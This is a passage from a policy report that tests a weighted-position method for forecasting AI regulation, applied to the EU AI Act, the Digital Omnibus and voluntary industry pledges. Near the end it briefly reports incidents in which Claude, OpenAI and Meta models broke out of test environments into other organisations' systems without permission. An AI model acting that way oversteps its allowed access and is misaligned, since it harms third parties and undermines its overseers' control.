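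Measurement errors may also make averages look better than they are, because errors tend to cancel out in an average, while the formula for a veto player's limit doubles them. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated negotiations that followed the take-it-or-leave-it model, then added random errors to the recorded positions and outcomes. A statistical test favoured the true model over Nash bargaining in 77% of runs when the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, but in under 2% when the standard deviation was 8 points.

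A reply, *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013), used simulated data closer to the positions researchers find. It concluded that measurement error was unlikely to have misled the earlier studies, and that the procedural model would have come out ahead if it had been true. The reply is probably right about the EU data as a whole, since its simulations are more realistic. Slapin's warning still applies to the AI map, where most scores could be off by 10 points. If the president's position is 40 give or take 10, the limit is 60 give or take 20. The average of ten actors' positions, with independent errors of 10 points each, would be off by only about 3.

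### The 90% figure

The best-known claim for these models is that they are right 90% of the time. It comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who evaluated the old challenge model for the agency. Bueno de Mesquita cites the figure for more than 1,700 cases but concedes that it is unclear how most of the assessments measured accuracy.

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the inputs had also been right about 90% of the time, which would mean the model had added nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green left out half of Feder's result. The model and the analysts were both on target about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye in about 60% of cases and the analysts half as often. When the two disagreed, the model was right.

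The reply answers Green's objection if Feder's scoring was sound. But "on target" and "bull's-eye" are judgements, and a scorer who knew which forecast came from the model could have favoured it. The 90% figure also can't be compared with the EU results, which are given as distances in points.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, raised two other problems. A forecaster can be right 90% of the time by predicting no rain in Phoenix, and the average of several experts' forecasts beats most of the individual experts. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answers the first by listing questions from past uses of the models, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini and what the Philippines would do about American military bases. These were hard questions, but the list doesn't show how often predicting "no change" would have been right.

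To answer Tetlock's point about simple methods, Bueno de Mesquita gave the new model data from 1980 on about 100 countries and forecast how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. A baseline that assumed no change beat the model in the 1980s, but the model did better after 1990. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because only the inputs dated from 1980. Bueno de Mesquita published the model in 2009, when everyone knew that many dictatorships had fallen.

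### Where averages fail

**Yes-or-no choices** have no middle outcome. Suppose Congress must either keep the chip bills in the defence package or drop them, and a weighted mean puts the outcome at 60. That number matches neither option, and it isn't a 60% probability either. The analyst should work out which side has the votes and the vetoes, and then give a probability.

Role-play is another option when a few parties face a single decision. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real but obscure conflicts to different groups and asked what the parties had decided. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, people using unaided judgement 28%, and groups that acted out the conflict 64%. Green (2004) followed up in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* with eight conflicts, including five from earlier research.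 Game theorists did no better than students (31% against 32%), and role-players got 62%. The cases were small disputes, such as a nurses' strike, so it's unclear how well role-play would work for a Senate with 100 members.

**Trades across issues** change outcomes, but a weighted mean misses them because it is calculated separately for each issue. Suppose a company, a senator and a trade group have equal power. The company wants preemption at 80, and the others want it at 20. The senator wants outside testing at 80, and the others want it at 20. The company gives preemption a salience of 90 and testing 30, the senator does the reverse, and the trade group gives both 60. The weighted mean is 50 on each issue. If the company and the senator agree to back each other's main demand, the mean rises to 60 on each. Both of them are better off, and the trade group is worse off on both issues. Bueno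 de Mesquita says that his own models are also less reliable where such deals are common.

Exaggerated opening positions cause a smaller problem. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2009), in *Compromise, exchange and challenge in the European Union*, quote an official who said that positions "tend to be more extreme" at the start and converge once people see what is feasible. If actors on both sides exaggerate equally, the mean barely moves. But if two equally strong actors want 30 and 70, and the second opens at 90, the forecast rises from 50 to 60.

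**Sudden events** change a forecast's inputs. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model pushed testing up the White House's agenda, which an average of the positions recorded in March could not have allowed for. An analyst can at most rerun the forecast with a few plausible shocks. Feder thought this was one of the main uses of the models, because it gives analysts a list of political changes to watch for.

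### Rules for a fair test

The map needs a test on decisions that have already happened, and it would be easy to make the results look good by accident. These rules should prevent most of that:

- Use only positions and saliences documented before the decision, and write down every setting, such as the chance of drift or the number of rounds, before calculating anything.
- Have someone who hasn't seen the forecast score the outcome.
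- Compare the forecast with simple baselines, at least the plain average of positions and the assumption that the reversion point will stay in place. A model that can't beat these isn't worth the work.
- Vary the weights across their whole ranges and report how far the forecast moves. In the car example, ignoring power gives 6.7 years, ignoring salience gives 7.5, and doubling the power of the three states that wanted ten years gives 8.3. All of these are earlier than the real outcome, so the weights alone don't explain the miss.
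- Include proposals that failed. A set of finished laws contains no stalemates, so it can't show whether the method would have predicted one.
- Report every miss in points, with the average and the median, and don't drop the cases that seem unusual in hindsight.

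## Tested on the EU AI Act

In November 2023 the EU's AI Act nearly failed over whether it should regulate foundation models at all. These are large models, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. The dispute is a good first test of the map because each side put its position in writing before the deal.

The scores below are judgements made for this test, not figures from the EU or a published study. The positions all date from before the deal, but the coder knew the outcome, which breaks one of the rules for a fair test.

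### What each side wanted

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and did not cover foundation models. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the debate. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. High-risk uses carry the heaviest duties in the Act short of a ban.

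Parliament adopted a milder position in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). The new Article 28b covered foundation models of every size (Fieldfisher, *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*). It would have required developers to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to safety, the environment and the rule of law, and to document any remaining risk.

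Spain held the Council's rotating presidency that autumn, so it negotiated for the EU governments. It wanted tiered rules, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Parliament accepted the idea in principle on 24 October (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). Under Spain's draft of 5 November, all developers would have to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

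A few days later, at a working group meeting that should have been routine, France and Germany, with Italy's support, rejected any rules on foundation models. Parliament's team left early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Act's chances had looked like "0% or 10%" as they left.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI and not in the technology. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets on their models, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

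The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept the tiers but softened the duties, and it didn't mention sanctions.

The dispute covered several of the eight objectives, including safety frameworks, testing and incident reports. The negotiators treated them as one question, so the test uses one scale.

| Score | Rules for foundation models |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No duties on models, only on the products built with them |
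| 20 | Developers follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets, with no penalties at first |
| 40 | The law makes every developer document its models |
| 60 | As at 40, and developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce their risks |
| 80 | Every developer must identify and reduce its models' risks |
| 100 | Every general-purpose model must meet the full requirements for high-risk AI |

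On this scale, Parliament's June text scores 80, Spain's draft 65, the description 60, the Commission's compromise 50 and the joint paper 20. Spain's draft scores slightly higher than the description because of the audits.

### The forecast

The Council is the hardest actor to score because it had no agreed position. One solution is to average its members' scores, weighted by population. France, Germany and Italy, which score 20, have about 47% of the EU's people. If the other 24 states backed Spain's draft, which scores 65, the Council's score is 0.47 × 20 + 0.53 × 65, or about 44. Assigning all 24 to Spain's draft is a big assumption, since most of those governments said little in public.

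The table shows the weighted mean for three ways of scoring the Council, using equal weights for the institutions and Council-heavy weights. The Council-heavy weights are the most extreme that the practitioners' ranges allow, with the Council at 100, Parliament at 45 and the Commission at 20. Salience is equal throughout, so it cancels out.

| Council's position | Equal weights | Council-heavy weights |
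| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 (the other 24 states prevail) | 65 | 67 |
| 44 (average by population) | 58 | 55 |
| 20 (the three states prevail) | 50 | 40 |

The negotiators agreed on provisional terms for general-purpose models in the early hours of 7 December. Under the final Act, every developer must document its models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also reduce the risks, secure the models, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

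These rules closely match the description at 60. With the Council at 44, equal weights miss by two points and Council-heavy weights by five.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing 50 would have missed by only 10, and most of the scores could be off by that much. The forecast also depends more on the Council's position than on the weights. Changing that position from 20 to 65 moves the Council-heavy forecast by 27 points, while changing the weights never moves the forecast by more than 10. If the three states care twice as much as the other 24, the Council's position falls to 36 and the two forecasts fall to 55 and 50. The weighted median does worse than the mean, forecasting 50 with equal weights and 44 with Council-heavy ones.

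The forecasts also depend on the date of the position used for Parliament. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that by 27 November Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct, provided that the law also required technical documentation and set binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. MEPs also suggested criteria for the tiers that could be updated as the technology changed. Using this later position, which scores 60, instead of the June text, which scores 80, lowers the forecasts to 51 and 49, further from the outcome.

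The deal almost exactly matched that fallback, so Parliament gave up much less in December than it had in the previous weeks. This complicates the usual account of the Act as a victory for lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that the deal left only transparency rules for most models and that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold at the time. But the three governments had wanted no binding rules on any model. *General-Purpose AI regulation* (Palaskas), which reports early findings from interviews and a survey, credits Parliament with getting provisions on general-purpose AI into the Act. The two accounts use different baselines. Parliament lost 20 points compared with its June text, and the three governments lost 40 compared with their paper.

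### One state short of a veto

The three governments represented more than enough of the EU's population to block the Act, but blocking it required at least four states. Any fourth state, even Malta, would have been enough. Without one, the other 24 could have passed the Act although they represented only 53% of the population.

If they had found one, the model's formula for a veto player would have applied. With no deal, the EU would have had no rules for foundation models, so the reversion point is 0, and an actor at 20 should accept nothing above 40. Nash bargaining between Parliament at 80 and the three states at 20 gives an even lower forecast, 26. The law came out at 60, and ambassadors from all 27 countries, including the three, approved it in February 2024.

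The missing fourth state explains part of this. Another reason is that the talks covered much more than foundation models, so if they had failed, governments would have lost the whole Act, including the parts they liked. Kohn and van Neerven put the real deadline at about February 2024, because Europe would elect a new Parliament in June, with a new Commission to follow. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, also thought there was little time left. Tudorache told IAPP that negotiators regarded 6 December as "the last date". Both sides had a lot to lose, which made threats to walk away less believable.

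Using a reversion point for foundation models alone therefore overstated the three governments' bargaining power. A better calculation would include what each actor stood to lose on every part of the law, but nobody has scored those losses.

The tiers also made the deal easier for the three governments to accept. Models from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were below the threshold, so their developers faced only the documentation duties. The law scores 40 for those models, the most the map predicted the three states would accept. The exact match depends on where the scale puts documentation, but the explanation is plausible. The heavier duties fell first on OpenAI, which had no government representing it in the negotiations.

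Negotiators may also have traded across issues. Governments wanted more freedom for police to use facial recognition in public places, and Tudorache described that issue, foundation models and enforcement as "interlinked". Negotiators settled foundation models first, and disagreement over law enforcement then held up the talks, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. That order is consistent with governments giving ground on models to gain on policing, but it isn't evidence that they did.

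The weighted mean got the overall strictness right, but it couldn't have predicted the tiers. A law at 58 could put moderate duties on every model, or light duties on most models and heavy ones on a few. Researchers at Stanford's centre for research on foundation models did better by reading the same positions. On 1 December, they proposed a compromise with transparency duties for all models and stricter duties for high-impact ones (Stanford CRFM, 2023). They pointed out that Parliament, Spain and the three governments already agreed on transparency. They got two details wrong, since they based the tiers on a model's impact on society and included outside audits, while the final Act uses computing power and doesn't require outside audits.

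### How two start-ups moved governments

Mistral was founded in spring 2023 and had 22 employees, while the largest technology companies had been lobbying on the Act for years. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, including ten for Google. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its own proposed wording beside each institution's text.

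The lobbying had some effect. Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk after Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met MEPs repeatedly in the spring. But France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules only in the autumn, after Mistral and Aleph Alpha had gained access to those countries' leaders.

In France, Mistral's main lobbyist was its co-founding adviser Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. As minister, O called for more regulation of AI. A year later he argued that Parliament's rules would in practice ban European language models, and helped organise an open letter against the Act from 150 companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat with O on a government committee on generative AI. A founder of another start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with Macron and Mistral, and said afterwards that it was the first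 time the state had announced something a week after he suggested it.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's August retreat. In lobby papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models.

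Aleph Alpha's public position was different. On the day of the October trilogue, it joined two other companies and a network of AI associations in a statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted documentation and internal testing for every model. Developers of closed models would also need outside testers before release and independent auditors afterwards, which goes further than the final Act. A coder using the statement would have put Aleph Alpha at about 60, and one using the lobby papers near 0. The German government's position was much closer to the lobby papers.

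The main argument in the three governments' paper, that the risks come from applications and not from the technology, matches Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. Microsoft had already used it with the Commission in March 2023, and OpenAI had made the same case before it released ChatGPT. The start-ups seem to have added very little to the argument, but they made it more persuasive because a government could present their interests as national ones.

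Governments had their own reasons. In April 2023, officials at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the subject was getting so much press. France wanted an AI industry before Mistral existed. The start-ups may have given ministers a reason to do what they already wanted to do. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the two companies were decisive, but its evidence is mostly about access and timing.

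*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the drafts and lobbying over 18 months and reaches a similar conclusion. Wang attributes the success of small European firms to better access, more credible information and values closer to the EU's. But the DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, wanted rules on foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. Being small and European wasn't enough, and these two firms were unusual because their governments saw them as national champions.

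A map based on company size would have missed the influence of start-ups such as Mistral. If the Council is at 65, as it seemed to be in October, the Council-heavy forecast is 67. Adding a row for Mistral at 20, with a generous power score of 5, lowers it to 66. Moving France, Germany and Italy from 65 to 20 lowers it to 55. Almost all of the start-ups' influence came through governments, so a coder who also gave the start-ups large power scores would count it twice.

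Each government's row on the map needs a note listing the companies that government treats as national champions, and a second forecast in which it adopts those companies' position. An analyst could have written part of that note by the summer of 2023, when Cédric O's job at Mistral and the open letter were public. Aleph Alpha's meetings were harder to find out about at the time.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. If it had, company size would matter more than this account suggests. But Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Both start-ups were content with the final text, which Mensch called "perfectly manageable for us".

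### The Digital Omnibus

The second test involves the same three institutions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The amendments mostly concern high-risk systems, which none of the eight objectives covers, but the Omnibus is still a useful test because it has a clear outcome and the institutions' positions were public.

The Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted to delay the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, the Commission's dates would move the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Conventus Law reports that Parliament and the Council had accepted both dates by the time the talks began.

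MEPs and governments disagreed about products that already had their own safety laws. Under the Act, a company that puts AI into a lift or a toy has to meet the high-risk requirements as well as the older rules for lifts or toys. The centre-right majority in Parliament, with Germany's support in the Council, wanted the Act to stop applying directly to many of these products. Centre-left MEPs and several other governments thought this would weaken safety. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

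The talks collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours, The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reported. Without an agreement, the first high-risk rules would have taken effect on 2 August without the standards companies needed. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who told Reuters that companies that had done their homework now faced "regulatory chaos".

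Negotiators reached a deal nine days later. Parliament had wanted to exempt 12 sectors but won an exemption only for machinery, according to Dell'Omodarme's *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment* (2026). The Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said she was "disappointed that Member States did not share our ambitions". The final law has a weaker mechanism for other products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Commission can limit the Act's application where another law has similar AI requirements, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

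Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. Another 174 members abstained, compared with 23 in March, which suggests that many disliked the compromise but didn't want to block it. The Council approved it on 29 June. All three institutions had wanted the new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The sector dispute can be scored from 0, for no exempt sectors, to 100, for all 12. Parliament was at 100 and the Council was close to 0, despite Germany. The Commission has no recorded position. Equal weights gave a forecast of 50, or six sectors, and Council-heavy weights gave 31, or nearly four. The outcome was one sector, or 8.

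Checking for vetoes gives a better forecast here. Nothing could pass without the Council, and on this issue taken by itself, the Council preferred the existing law to any exemption, so the forecast is 0. Parliament could threaten to block the whole package, but its majority wanted the delay at least as much as the governments did, so the deadline put more pressure on Parliament to give way.

The size of the error depends on how much the mechanism for other products is worth, which nobody will know until the Commission has used it. If it counts as a fifth of an exemption for each of the remaining 11 sectors, the outcome is 27, and the Council-heavy forecast is off by only four points.

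Parliament did better on a subject that the Commission's original proposal hadn't covered. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people. Parliament asked for a ban on AI "nudifier" apps in March, and the governments accepted it in full. A forecast made in November 2025 would not have included this issue. The ban may also have made the rest of the package easier to vote for, especially for MEPs who disliked the delay.

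### What the method got right and missed

The table compares the forecasts on all three issues with the no-decision baseline. For the delay, 0 means the original dates and 100 means the Commission's dates.

| Issue | Outcome | Equal weights | Council-heavy weights | No decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation models, 2023 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 0 |
| Delay to high-risk rules, 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
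| Exempt sectors, 2026 | 8 | 50 | 31 | 0 |
| Average miss | – | 15 | 9 | 56 |
| Median miss | – | 2 | 5 | 60 |

The delay was easy to forecast because the institutions already agreed on the dates. Excluding it, the forecasts missed by an average of 22 points with equal weights and 14 points with weights that favor the Council. The weighted mean missed by about 22 points on the 162 older EU issues, so these results are about as good as expected from that record.

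Council-heavy weights did better on average, as Thomson and Hosli found for older EU decisions. But the whole advantage comes from the exemptions, and it would be different if the Council's position had been softer than 0. Both sets of weights are worth keeping until there are more finished laws to test them on.

The method was most useful for finding where the sides agreed. In 2023 every side wanted developers to publish some documentation, and in 2026 every institution wanted the same delay. Anyone who filled in the table could have seen this while the press was reporting that the talks might fail.

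The biggest misses came from assuming that an actor's row stays the same. France and Germany changed position within weeks in 2023, after Parliament thought it had a deal on tiers. Parliament shifted more slowly, from wanting stricter rules than the Council in 2023 to wanting looser ones in 2026, because the 2024 election had moved its majority to the right. A map from December 2023 would have been wrong about Parliament's position on the Omnibus. Coders should therefore score the current majority's documents after every election, even if the institution's power hasn't changed.

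## Tested on voluntary commitments

In the AI Act talks, 24 governments could have outvoted France, Germany and Italy, but nobody can outvote a company that refuses to make a voluntary commitment. The map therefore predicts that where no government can compel companies to commit, the text will settle near what the least willing important company accepts, or that company will stay out.

Suppose three hypothetical developers have ideal points of 60, 40 and 15, and the reversion point is 0. Under the veto formula, the least willing developer accepts anything up to 30, so a pledge that needs all three signatures can't go higher. A sponsor who accepts only the other two signatures can go up to 80.

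The possibility of a law changes which pledges a developer will accept, because refusing no longer guarantees that nothing happens. Suppose the developer at 15 sees an even chance that, without a pledge, a government will pass a law at 60. If it refuses, its expected distance from its own position is half of 45 (the distance to the law) plus half of 15 (the distance to having no rule), or 30. It will therefore accept a pledge at up to 45 if signing rules out the law. If signing only halves the chance of a law, it will accept a pledge at up to 40.

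As worded, the prediction can hardly fail, since every company either signs or doesn't. A harder test is whether someone could have used the map to predict which company would hold out and which clauses would be softened. The eight scales don't help much with the clauses, because they describe laws and most unenforced promises score 25 or less on them, so this test compares the wording instead.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

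On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities and develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. They also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society and use AI to help with large social problems. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in July 2024.

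Two limits in the text made it easy for Meta to sign. Promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, and the promise to protect weights covered only "proprietary and unreleased" ones. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier and could continue publishing weights. This fits the prediction, but the drafting was private, and the text alone isn't evidence that Meta asked for either limit.

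The companies meant their commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the September fact sheet also presented them as interim measures. Some signatories may therefore have expected a law whether or not they signed.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

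The method can't distinguish a broken commitment from one that a company kept but didn't disclose. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so the 17% security score is probably the least reliable number in the study. The overall average is harder to explain this way, because several of the commitments were promises to publish something.

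### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. The signatories were more international than those of any other commitment discussed here, and included Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to describe the point at which a severe risk would become "intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that point.

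As written, that is the strictest promise in any of the texts tested here. But no one was responsible for checking compliance, and each company set its own thresholds, so even the least willing signatory had nothing to object to.

Compliance was better than the lack of enforcement would suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit opened. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 published frameworks by late 2025. So nine of the 17 signatories that started without a framework produced one, some of them after the deadline. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for a final version, as TechCrunch reported in May 2025.

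The contents of the frameworks were weaker. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied every rival's best practices would have reached only 52%. The scores measure how much room the pledge left companies, not whether they broke it, since it never mentioned most of the 65 criteria.

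California's frontier law now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, so anyone repeating the count could not treat a new framework from one of them in 2026 as evidence that the Seoul pledge worked.

### How the Code of Practice changed between drafts

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary in a narrower sense, because the duties come from the AI Act and bind every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. A company that doesn't sign has to show in its own way that it complies.

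The Commission appointed 13 experts, who began drafting in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The next table tracks three demands through the last three versions.

| Demand | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
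| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must address | An optional risk to consider | One list again, but discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must always assess |
| Datasets bought or taken from others | Check them for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to get information about them | No such duty |
| Infringing uses of a model | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output | Prohibited in the terms of use, with technical safeguards against infringing output |

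Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl published in April 2025, attributes the changes in the third draft to the large technology companies. It draws on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Google and Microsoft had both asked member states, in identical wording, to make discrimination an optional risk. Both also objected to the copyright checks, which they thought would reverse the burden of proof. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said it wouldn't sign without significant changes.

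The investigators also found that access was unequal. The working group chairs held separate workshops for model providers, and 15 of the companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an app, where participants voted on the questions, and could speak only if they had a slot. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and was told there that only minor changes were still possible.

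The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That's hard to reconcile with separate workshops for one group. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, calling the arrangement a possible compromise. The AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, and the chairs needed to know from the companies whether the measures could work. Google, meanwhile, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

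The leaked papers show what the companies asked for, and the third draft shows that they got much of it. This doesn't prove that the papers persuaded the drafters, since many companies and the US government were pressing for similar changes that spring. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from a common source. The investigation is weakest on the consultants who helped run the process. All three firms had commercial ties to large developers, but insiders said the firms organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them limited influence over the text.

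The final text also doesn't fully fit the watchdogs' account, which they published before that text existed. It restored the ban on infringing uses and dropped the two-tier list of risks, but it entirely removed the duty to check other people's datasets. Of these three demands, the companies won one outright, lost one and partly won the third.

### Who signed the Code, and who didn't

Twenty-six organisations had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". None of the big Chinese developers signed.

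Meta's refusal to sign is the strongest support for the prediction, because Meta had publicly stated its position months earlier. A coder reading the lobby papers of early 2025 would have named Meta as the company most likely to refuse. Google had also cast doubt on signing, but it signed.

The drafters therefore seem to have stopped at a text that Google would accept, even though Meta, the least willing company, would not. A civil society participant described the pressure to the investigators: "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke". Meta's refusal didn't have that effect. The Act still bound the company, so the Commission could do without its signature more easily than the sponsors of the 2023 pledge could have. The prediction needs to define an important company more narrowly, as one whose absence would make the text pointless.

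The map would not have predicted xAI's partial signature. Its only score for xAI, 50 on liability, suggests a fairly cooperative company, and the dispute was about copyright, which isn't one of the map's eight objectives.

The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Its power to fine developers took effect in August 2026. Outsiders will find compliance hard to measure because companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

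### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September. It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The six signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Code, did not sign.

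Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
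3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everybody above.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The clause on hacking came from recent experience. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other people's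 systems. An internal checking team is little use if executives can ignore it, so the board committee may be the most valuable of the four layers.

Two months is too short to measure compliance. There won't be much to measure later either, since the auditors report to the board and the four layers include no promise to publish their findings. In 2023 the companies did promise public reports, which made a scorecard possible. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

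All the expected holdouts signed, so the prediction implies a text that the least willing of them could accept, and the actual text seems to fit. Meta wanted no binding rule on testing, and it signed a promise to hire an auditor of its choice. Some of what the companies promised was new, though, since an outside audit of a company's controls goes further than the testing of individual models promised in 2023.

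### Early access and the export order

The 2026 early-access framework is harder to classify. In spring, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Under a draft order, the government would have asked companies for 90 days of access before release. Trump withdrew the order hours before the planned signing in May, over worries that it would slow American companies in the race with China.

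The version Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days of early access, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling the cut "the AI industry's latest victory". The access would go to the government and some operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed licensing. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that a licence would have needed authority from Congress.

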